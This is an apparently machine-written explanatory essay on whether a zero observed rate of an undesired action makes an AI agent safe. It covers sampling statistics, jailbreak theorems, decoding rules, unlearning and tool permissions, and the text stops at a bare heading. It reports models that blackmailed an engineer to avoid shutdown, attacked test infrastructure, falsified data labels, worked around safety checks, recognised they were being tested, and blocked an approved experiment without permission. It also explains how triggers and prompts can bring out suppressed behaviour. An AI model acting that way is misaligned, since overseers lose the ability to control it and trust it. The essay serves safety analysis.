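# Is an AI agent safe once the probability of an undesired action has been driven to zero?

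## The claim and the quantities it rests on

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out with little human direction. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time, with tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email account. The model reads an instruction, writes a command for a tool, reads the result and writes the next command, until the task ends.

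Agents sometimes take actions that nobody wanted. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Developers test for such actions, train their models to avoid them and publish how often they still occur. When that rate is at or near zero, the agent may seem safe, at least from that kind of harm.

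Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a rate of zero for one undesired action, blackmail. The company tested its models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, but models since Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic writes, "never engage in blackmail" on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another zero. OpenAI took very hard problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and hid a second prize in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model had no legitimate reason to attack. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither company treats its zero as proof of general safety. Anthropic concedes that its auditing cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude, and OpenAI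 warns that its result does not establish how Astra would behave around other limits.

Such numbers are still useful. Because a deletion either happened or did not, two people can agree on the count even if they disagree about what goes on inside the model. Counts also allow comparison. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both models, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this drop in support of the statement that Astra is "better aligned". Developers can also use a count as a target for training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical companion to Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate of misaligned actions on three tests from 22% to about 3% by training a model on examples that included ethical reasoning. For accidents in ordinary work, users should want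 a lower rate, because halving the rate halves the number of accidents if the work stays the same.

### Rates and the inputs behind them

The *named action* is the undesired action whose probability has supposedly been driven to zero, such as deleting a user's files without permission. The *input* is everything in the agent's context when it acts: instructions, conversation, documents and the results of earlier tool calls.

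An agent can act differently on the same input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function that turns a text into a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or part of one. The software draws one token at random from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats this. Two runs from the same input can therefore diverge at any token, and one may end in a deletion while the other does not.

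Each input has its own *elicitation probability*, the probability that the agent takes the named action on that input. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The direct way to estimate the probability is to run the same input many times and count how often the action occurs, which requires a human or automated judge to decide which outputs qualify. Small changes in wording can change it a lot. In simulated cybersecurity exercises reported in OpenAI's Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

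A single figure for the whole agent has to combine these probabilities somehow. The usual way is to weight them by an *input distribution*, which states how often each input occurs in a given setting, such as a test or a deployment. If f(x) is the frequency of input x and p(x) its elicitation probability, then

average rate = Σ f(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Suppose an agent only ever received the Institute's two versions of the instructions. If it received each version half of the time, the average rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 6.2%. If 99 exercises in 100 carried the explicit prohibition, the average would be 0.01 × 12% + 0.99 × 0.4%, or about 0.5%, even though the agent had not changed. The *worst-case rate*, the highest elicitation probability over all inputs the agent could receive, is 12% in both cases.

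An average rate therefore means little until someone specifies the distribution it is averaged over, which is hard to do for open-ended text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key challenge in estimating such probabilities. A tester also has to sample both the inputs and the model's outputs for each input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats these as the two axes of safety evaluation and notes that testers usually draw only one or a few outputs per input.

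The remaining quantity is *exposure*, the number of occasions on which the agent could take the named action during deployment. Over n occasions with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues give the probability of at least one occurrence as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

They point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

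### Two agents with the same average rate

Two imaginary agents do office work. Agent A deletes the user's data whenever a certain phrase appears in its input, and never otherwise. The phrase appears in one in ten million ordinary tasks. Agent B deletes the data with probability one in ten million on every task, whatever the input.

Agent A has an elicitation probability of 1 on one ten-millionth of the tasks and 0 on the rest. Agent B has an elicitation probability of one ten-millionth on every task, so the two agents have the same average rate. Someone who runs 100,000 ordinary tasks on either agent will see no deletion with probability (1 − 0.0000001)^100,000, or about 0.99, and that clean record will look the same for both agents.

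The worst-case rate is 1 for A and 0.0000001 for B. The phrase is a *trigger*, an input or a feature of inputs on which the elicitation probability is far above the average rate. Whether the trigger matters depends on how the inputs arise.

| Situation | Chance of at least one deletion, agent A | Chance of at least one deletion, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary tasks, drawn independently | 1% | 1% |
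| 100 ordinary tasks, 1,000 runs of each | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 million ordinary tasks | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 tasks from someone who knows the phrase | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 ordinary tasks after the phrase has spread to one task in 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% |

Repeating the same hundred tasks is a reasonable way to look for B's fault, but it is nearly useless for finding A's, because a harmless input lacks the phrase however many times it is run. In ordinary use on a large scale, the agents are equally dangerous, with one deletion expected from each per ten million tasks. An attacker who knows the phrase can make A fail every time, but can only keep trying against B, because no wording is more likely than any other to make B fail.

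The situation in the last row can arise without an attacker. If a popular document template includes the phrase, A's average rate rises ten-thousandfold without any change to A, and the failures occur together in every copy of the agent that opens the template.

Real agents fall between A and B. Jones and colleagues found small but non-zero elicitation probabilities on many queries, including some that a model refuses nearly every time, which resembles B. They also found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which resembles A. A reader cannot tell from an average rate alone how closely an agent resembles either case.

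### Three meanings of "zero"

People who say that the probability of an action is zero may mean any of three things.

An *observed zero* is the absence of the named action in a finite number of trials. Anthropic's blackmail result and OpenAI's infrastructure result are both observed zeros. How much such a result reveals about the agent depends on how many trials there were and which inputs they used. OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces report a 0.0% rate of destructive actions, but a single failure in 3,000 runs would also round to 0.0%. The observed rate can also change when the inputs do. In the same tests, the rate of service disruption was 0.0% when the model worked without OpenAI's policy on asking users for confirmation, and 0.3% when the input included that policy, which is a safety measure, though a gap that small may be chance.

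A *very small rate* is a different claim, because it means the action does happen. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks come to 0.063%, which would mean about 630 flags in a million similar tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports both a small rate and an observed zero. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and found no instance of overtly malicious action. OpenAI counts tasks, whereas Anthropic counts completions, meaning single responses by the model, and an agent may produce many of those in one task. If each completion carried the same independent 0.01% risk of such a workaround, a task of fifty completions would include at least one about 0.5% of the time.

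An *exact zero* is an elicitation probability of zero on every possible input. Language models seldom have one, because the standard last step of the computation gives every token some positive probability. A command to delete files therefore stays possible, however unlikely, unless other software removes the option. Nazeri and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt sampled at two temperatures. Temperature controls how readily the software picks unlikely tokens. Their sample contained no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but does not rule any of them out, so the result at 0.7 was only an observed zero. By contrast, an agent with no means of deleting files has an exact zero for deletion, which can be established without test runs.

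### The argument in premises

The inference from zero to safety can now be set out in steps:

1. The probability that the agent takes the named action is zero.
2. It is zero on every input the agent will meet, including inputs that someone chooses in order to provoke the action.
3. The harm cannot come about without the named action.

Therefore the agent is safe from that harm.

The argument is valid, but "zero" in premise 1 is ambiguous. If it means an exact zero, premise 2 follows. If it means an observed zero, which is all a test can establish, premise 2 needs its own support. The argument is most persuasive, and weakest, when a developer establishes an observed zero and a reader takes it to be exact. A more modest version replaces "zero" with "small enough" and concludes only that the harm is unlikely over a stated exposure. That version can also be sound, but someone has to supply the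 probability and the exposure.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Trials and a confidence bound provide evidence about the first. The bound is a statistical limit on how high the true rate of the action could be when it has not occurred in any trial. The trials also need a judge that recognises the action when it occurs.

More trials of the same kind add little support for the second premise, which concerns inputs outside the test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified no labels. A tester who had used only the second prompt would have missed the behaviour. Training can also improve test results without a matching improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found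 that training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misalignment on separate audits. Another difficulty is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test may behave differently in deployment, even on otherwise similar inputs. Apollo saw Astra express evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Deliberately chosen inputs are even harder to cover. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves under certain assumptions that prompts can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare without removing it.

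The third premise is about the world around the agent more than about the agent. If an agent overwrites a professor's notes with blank pages, the notes are just as lost as if it had deleted them, but a count of deletions would miss it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory, each working on an experiment it had objected to, and looked for covert sabotage. Ten of the models committed none in 200 runs, but in 70 of those runs they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team about it. Telling the team makes the damage far easier to repair, but a laboratory that needed the experiment to run as approved would still not have got it.

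Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, had this kind of substitution in mind when he looked at Astra's near-zero scores. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he compared the improvement to "whack-a-mole" and suspected that OpenAI had suppressed particular behaviours without removing the drives behind them. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether he is right. Supporting premise 3 requires listing the other ways the harm could happen and examining each one.

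## Why a small remaining probability may not be enough

The strongest argument for requiring a probability of zero, rather than a very small one, concerns behaviours that training has suppressed but not removed, as Greenblatt suspected was the case with Astra's. Wolf and colleagues presented this argument in 2023 as a theorem about language models.

A very low probability of an undesired action may not be enough when someone is trying to cause that action. In most fields a small enough probability of failure is acceptable, and few users would ask for more from an agent that deleted their files once in a billion tasks. But that rate is an average over ordinary inputs, and someone who wants the files deleted will choose unusual ones. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a few sentences of text can make a very rare behaviour the usual one, and that making the behaviour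 rarer beforehand only slightly increases the amount of text needed.

### A model made of two components

The framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, uses a function B to score every sentence from −1 (worst) to +1 (best) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's *behaviour score* is the average of B over the sentences it could produce next, weighted by probability. For a named action, B could be −1 for any sentence that carries out the action and +1 for all others. An agent with elicitation probability p then has a behaviour score of 1 − 2p, so a score of −0.7 corresponds to an elicitation probability of 85%.

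Language models learn from many kinds of text, and some of it shows conduct that nobody wants from an assistant. Wolf and colleagues therefore write the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of two others:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ and P₊ are the model's ill-behaved and well-behaved components, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. It is as if one of two authors were picked at random, the bad one with probability α, and then wrote the whole text. On this account, safety training makes α small.

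The theorem needs two further conditions. The ill-behaved component has to stay bad, meaning that its behaviour score is at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. The components also have to remain *distinguishable*. Given the text so far, a sentence may be more probable under P₋ than under P₊. The logarithm of that ratio, averaged over sentences drawn from P₋, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The components have distinguishability β if this average stays above β however long the text from P₋ has become. (All logarithms here are natural.)

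### How a prompt changes the odds

Someone who sees only the opening of a text can still guess which author wrote it. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds of P₋ after prompt s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is a thousand times more probable under P₋ than under P₊ multiplies the odds of P₋ by a thousand. On average, each sentence typical of P₋ adds at least β to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by at least about e^β. The model's continuation comes from the mixture with these new weights, so once P₋ has nearly all the weight, the output is close to what P₋ alone would produce. This follows from the mixture alone, so the model does not have to calculate any odds.

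Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Meta's Llama models that log(1/α) could lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20 (α is about two in a billion) and β is 10, each typical sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

| Sentences typical of P₋ in the prompt | Weight of P₋ | Weight of P₋ if α is a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million billion |
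| 1 | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100 billion |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 99.995% | 2% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

Without such sentences in the input, 10,000 test runs would have about one chance in 50,000 of drawing on P₋ at all. For either value of α, the test would almost certainly show no undesired actions.

### The theorem in numbers

Theorem 1 states that for any tolerance ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's behaviour score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

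(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β.

With the same values and ε = 0.1, this comes to (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds log(1,000,000)/10, or about 1.4 sentences, so the attacker has to write four whole sentences instead of three.

For a named action such as deletion, suppose that P₋ deletes at least 90% of the time after any prompt, so that γ is −0.8. The theorem then guarantees that a trigger exists for any nonzero α, however small. A trigger here is a prompt that brings the score below −0.7, which raises the elicitation probability above 85%.

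Theorem 1 shows that one suitable prompt exists. A further theorem covers prompts drawn at random from P₋, whose effect varies from draw to draw. With the values above, nine in ten such prompts would work at about five sentences long if that variation is at the low end of the estimated range, and at about forty if it is at the high end. However, an attacker has no direct access to P₋ and would need a substitute for it.

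Developers usually add other protections, and Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three of them. The first is a preset prompt that tells the model to behave well. Its sentences count as evidence for P₊, which the attacker has to outweigh, so the attack length guaranteed to suffice grows in proportion to the length of the preset prompt. With the ratios they measured in one experiment and a 10% chance of failure, ten sentences of preset prompt add about twenty sentences to the attack. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies also mean the user must write more. The third protection is to generate n replies and keep the best, which adds only log(n)/β sentences to the attack. A thousand candidate replies would add just 0.7 of a sentence, because nearly all the candidates are bad once P₋ dominates.

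A developer might instead try to stop the prompt from shifting the model's behaviour so strongly. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) argues that this vulnerability comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. Users value language models largely for that ability. If he is right, developers cannot fully remove the vulnerability without severely damaging in-context learning.

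### Evidence from real models

Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so they used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to show the bad side of a trait they called agreeableness, and used it as P₋. They used the original chat model as P₊ when they estimated β, which was about 20.

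The chat model was then given longer and longer stretches of text from the fine-tuned copy. Its output distribution moved towards the copy's, and it stopped behaving well after about three sentences, close to the length that the fitted values predicted. A default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The experiment shows that text from a badly behaved model can shift a well-behaved model toward the same behavior at roughly the predicted speed. It does not show that the chat model contained the fine-tuned copy as a component. The change was in what the model wrote about itself, and no tools were involved. Because the result covers one model from 2023, it gives no value of α or β for a current agent.

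Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller for the base model, which had not gone through safety training. They conjecture that safety training may both lower α and raise β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts α from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻³⁰, a factor of nearly 500 million, while β rises from 4 to 20. At ε = 0.1, the prompt length guaranteed to elicit misbehavior would fall from 3.4 sentences to 1.7. The model would misbehave far less often in ordinary use but be easier to prompt into misbehaving.

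In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) examined whether training changes only the prior weights of behaviours. They derived a formula for how a model's behaviour changes with the number of examples in its prompt, with separate terms for the prior weight of a behaviour and the model's knowledge of it. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. This is what we would expect from Wolf and colleagues' account.

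Arora and colleagues trained small models on five artificial text sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mainly shifted the priors, but more of it also damaged the models' knowledge of the other four sources, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Training can therefore change a component itself, not just its prior, at least in a toy setting. The Bayesian formula fitted the full data no better than simpler curves did, although it was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports another pattern that fits the theory, an S-shaped rise in the model's apparent belief as examples accumulate. Wolf and colleagues' formula implies the same shape, with little change at first and then a sudden switch.

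### Why the theorem does not make zero sufficient

According to the theorem, if α is positive and the assumptions hold, some prompt makes the model misbehave. Treating zero as the criterion of safety requires a different claim, that if α is zero, no prompt does. This does not follow from the theorem, just as "if it rains, the street gets wet" does not guarantee a dry street on a day without rain.

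Agent A, one of the two imaginary office agents, deletes data only when its trigger phrase appears, so it has no component that deletes after every prompt. α is therefore zero in every decomposition the theorem allows, but the agent's worst-case deletion rate is 1.

Agent B has the same small, positive probability of deletion on every input, so no prompt can raise it. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for B, so at least one of its assumptions must be false too. B's failures are scattered accidents with no persistent bad author behind them. The theorem applies only to a positive α, which is different from a positive elicitation probability.

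An exact zero rules out the named action by definition, so no theorem is needed. It is also a much stronger condition than α = 0, and an observed zero establishes neither condition.

The theorem undermines the inference from a small average rate to a small worst-case rate. A developer who relies on that inference needs something more, such as evidence that prompts cannot raise the probability of the undesired action much, or a reliable restriction on the inputs the agent can receive.

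### When a small probability could be enough

A small α might still offer protection if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. The assumption that P₋ stays bad after every prompt is very strict, since even someone who writes a malicious forum post may write something decent in another context. But an attack can work as long as P₋ misbehaves after the particular prompt the attacker uses, so a component that is only sometimes bad can still be dangerous.

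Persistent distinguishability matters more. Suppose that the first typical sentence adds 10 to the logarithm of the odds of P₋, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 20, however long the prompt. If log(1/α) is 30, the odds of P₋ then stay below e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and making α smaller gives real protection. Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the divergence declines more slowly, as a power law, though the required prompt length then depends on α in a different way. They measured the divergence on short prompts, and it may not persist over a thousand sentences.

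The prompt also has to fit into the model's context. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but an agent that reads long documents and tool results would need a generous limit. At β = 10, a hundred typical sentences multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so α would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to keep P₋ at even odds. No test could confirm a probability that small. The theorem gives upper bounds on the prompt length needed, so a shorter prompt may work, and a limit below the stated length does not prove safety.

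Finally, the guarantee covers only the next sentence. That may be enough for a single command that deletes a folder, but covering a harm that takes fifty coordinated steps would require a version of the theorem for longer units of text, with different values of α and β.

### An argument from the outputs that remain

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a persistent bad component. It divides a prompt into a concept, which is what the request is about, and a query, which is how the request is worded. The attacker can change only the query. For each harmful concept, the model has both safe and harmful possible answers. The key assumption is that safety training makes the harmful answers improbable but does not eliminate them.

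A *jailbreak*, in their definition, is a prompt that raises the total probability of harmful answers to at least a threshold p. The threshold can be low, because an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. They also assume that the attacker can shift the model's answer probabilities toward harmful answers by up to a fixed distance.

Under the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 1 − c · r. The value of r is small when the attacker is strong or when harmful answers far outnumber safe ones. The value of c measures how tightly the possible results of training cluster in the region that is too safe for the attacker to overcome. If r is 0.001 and c is 1, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 99.9%. With the same r, the bound falls to 90% if c is 100, and to zero if c is 1,000, at which point the theorem no longer guarantees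 the attacker any chance of success.

Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but this is true only while c is moderate, and good safety training tries to make c large. Su and colleagues also assume the attacker's power over the output, while Wolf and colleagues derive it from the mixture, but the account by Su and colleagues covers answers longer than a single sentence. They list conversations with many steps as a limitation, which matters for agents.

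In a practical test, Su and colleagues changed the training objective to favour safe answers to harmful requests, and average attack success on one benchmark fell from 42% to 37%. Their theorem, like Wolf and colleagues', does not show that a model is safe once its harmful answers are gone from the set they consider.

### Whether some input can produce any output

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) makes no assumptions about training. It proves that the layers of modern transformers, the networks behind most language models, are *surjective* for almost all settings of their parameters. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

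The core of the proof is short. Such a layer takes a list of numbers x, normalises it, computes some continuous function f of the result and adds that to x. Normalisation keeps its result within a fixed size, so whatever f adds is bounded too. To obtain a chosen output y, one needs an x that satisfies

x = y − f(normalised x).

The right-hand side always stays within a ball of a certain radius. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input. Stacking layers preserves the property. Safety training changes f but keeps it continuous, so the argument still applies.

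Jiang and Haghtalab show that for many tokens, some input would make the token almost certain, which is a stronger result than every token keeping some positive probability. But their inputs are arbitrary lists of numbers fed directly into the network, whereas a user can send only text, which produces a limited set of such lists. They state that the theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. They also prove that some outputs become unreachable over two steps of generation, when the network's first output becomes part of its next input. This does not prove safety, since the unreachable outputs may all be harmless. The theorems bear more directly on robots, whose inputs are continuous sensor readings. For one common design, almost any sequence of movements has some sequence of inputs that would cause it.

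Someone with access to a model's internals can steer it by adding a vector to its intermediate computations. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that the resulting internal states almost surely match no state that a text prompt could produce. A successful attack on the internals is therefore not evidence that a prompt could do the same, though a prompt might still lead to the same deletion command through a different internal state.

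*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer with finite numerical precision can reliably produce only finitely many texts. Most long sequences are unreachable, meaning that no prompt makes them more than 50% likely. This limit offers little protection when the harmful output is a short command. In the paper's experiments on small open models, which used optimised vectors in place of text prompts, nearly all targets were reachable up to a critical length, and success dropped sharply beyond it.

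Even where a harmful prompt exists, finding it may be hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that deciding whether any prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce a given answer is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against taking comfort from this kind of hardness, because an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases and people regularly find jailbreaks. The same hardness also makes it hard for a developer to prove that no harmful prompt exists, since that requires ruling out every possible prompt, while an attacker needs only one that works.

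## Ways of lowering the probability and the kind of zero each gives

Developers can train a model to avoid the undesired action, restrict how the software picks tokens, keep the model from gaining knowledge the action requires, or remove the means of carrying the action out. Any of these can produce zero occurrences in a test. Only removing the means can guarantee a probability of exactly zero, and only if someone has defined the action precisely enough for software to recognise it.

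### Training

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all tokens j.

Softmax gives every token some probability, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) lists this as a limitation, and *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) notes that zeros appear only if scores tend to minus infinity.

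Training lowers the scores of tokens that lead to the unwanted action, whether the training examples are refusals or ethical dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues used. Suppose one harmless token scores 30 points more than the first token of a deletion command, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then begins the command with probability e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. No ordinary test would detect this, but a service that faced the same choice a trillion times a day would still begin a deletion about once every eleven days.

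The software divides all scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, the gap of 30 becomes about 43, and the probability falls to about one in four billion billion.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small probability can round to exactly zero. This takes a gap of roughly 100 in the usual 32-bit format and about 17 in one common 16-bit format. The zero comes from rounding and holds only on inputs where the gap is that wide.

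The gap depends on the input as well as the training. If a different wording narrows it from 30 to 2, the probability of beginning the command rises from one in ten trillion to 12%. Training therefore gives a small rate, which a test may record as an observed zero. Developers must also retune refusals for every release, according to Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), who describe them in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* as a jailbreakable layer on top of knowledge the model still has.

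A developer could replace softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros. Sparsemax, proposed in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, picks the probability distribution closest to the list of scores. With two tokens, a gap of 1 between their scores is enough to give the lower-scoring token a probability of exactly zero, where softmax would give it 27%. But on any input where the gap is smaller than 1, that token's probability is above zero.

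### Decoding rules

A more common way to get zeros is to keep softmax and discard some tokens before drawing one. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines the two best-known rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens and draws from them, so the model cannot produce any other token on that input.

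Suppose a developer sets p to 0.95. On one input, a harmless token has a probability of 96% and the first token of a deletion command has 3%. The harmless token reaches 95% by itself, so the software discards the rest and the deletion cannot begin. On a slightly different input, the probabilities are 94% and 4%. It now takes both tokens to reach 95%, so the software keeps both, and after rescaling the deletion begins with probability 4/98, or about one run in 25.

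Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so each input has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, and a tester learns nothing by repeating it. The average rate is the share of inputs on which the agent deletes something. In the office example, greedy decoding would probably stop Agent B's deletions, which come from unlucky draws. It would not stop Agent A's, because the deletion command ranks first whenever the trigger phrase appears.

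Greedy decoding is not certain to fix even B, because a series of likely tokens can add up to an unlikely text. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, ordinary sampling produces the whole text in about seven of every ten billion runs, while greedy decoding produces it every time. If that text contains a deletion, a deletion that was rare under sampling becomes certain on that input.

None of these decoding rules prevents an input from making the unwanted token the most likely one. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes how a prompt could do this. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can also choose a different decoding rule.

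Developers use truncation mainly to improve the text, but even then it can discard good words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which assigned 96% to "is" after the words "My name". With p at 0.95, the software would discard "was", a good continuation. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) proves that a probability threshold can exclude every token that could never occur in real text, but also shows that it necessarily discards some that could.

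### Removing knowledge

Some harmful actions require knowledge that a model could do without. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over a model's capabilities as a separate goal from aligning it with human values. They can filter this knowledge out of the training data or try to remove it from a trained model, which is called unlearning.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch without it. The models kept their useful abilities, but their margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. If an unfiltered model scored 55% on a hypothetical four-option test, 30 points above chance, a drop of that size would put the filtered model at 45%.

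Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, published a comparison for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, when it released the model in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had seen the model's hacking ability grow during training and traced the growth to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

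Filtering doubled the share of unsolved tasks, but the released model still solved four in five. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The additional training had raised the score by 57 points, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Much of the skill presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, not to reach zero. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

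Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic designed a model from which they could later remove knowledge. They added a small module of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. When training on virology text, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token, but the module is updated more often than the general weights. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned from that text. The team trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general material and about 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive fields, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as never training on the sensitive data.

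The team then fine-tuned the models on malicious data to see whether the knowledge would come back. In a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, the knowledge recovered almost to the level of a model trained on all the data, while filtering and deleting modules remained largely effective. Roland and colleagues conclude that MaxEnt suppresses knowledge without removing it. A low score after unlearning may therefore last only until someone trains the model further, a particular concern for open-weight models.

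A larger model can score better on removal and still have more dangerous knowledge. The team scored each model by how far through training the all-data model had reached the same performance. By that relative measure, removal improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text and did not test actions. Filtering also takes more training runs, needing five to produce the five versions that the modular method got from one. Anthropic has not applied the modular method to its production models.

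Removing knowledge makes an attempted action less likely to succeed, which may produce an observed zero in a test. It cannot help prevent an agent from deleting files, since any useful office agent has to know how files work. An agent that reads documents or searches the web may also find the missing knowledge there.

### Withholding tools and permissions

Software outside the model can stop an action regardless of what the model writes. For example, a deletion command fails if the agent's account lacks permission to delete.

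Computer security has long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically break this principle, because they can use all their tools whether or not the current task needs them. Withholding a tool also prevents the agent from doing good with it. For example, an agent that cannot delete anything cannot free up space on a full disk.

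Removing a tool reduces the probability of an action to zero only if no remaining tool can perform it. An agent with no deletion tool can still delete files if it can run a Python script. *Tether* (2026) describes this gap for network access, where a system that checks each command separately can miss a request made inside a script. Tether therefore applies its rules to the side effects it observes, such as changes to files, and tracks where data flows over many steps.

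Permission to use a tool may also be too broad. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), a model with a payment tool on its list of approved tools can send money to anyone. *Trident* (2026) describes narrower rules set by an administrator, who could let an agent pay at most $5,000, and only to a vendor on file. A language model then reads the user's request and writes tighter limits for that task. If it writes them badly, the agent may be able to do more than the task requires, but never more than the administrator's rules permit.

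### Shields in reinforcement learning

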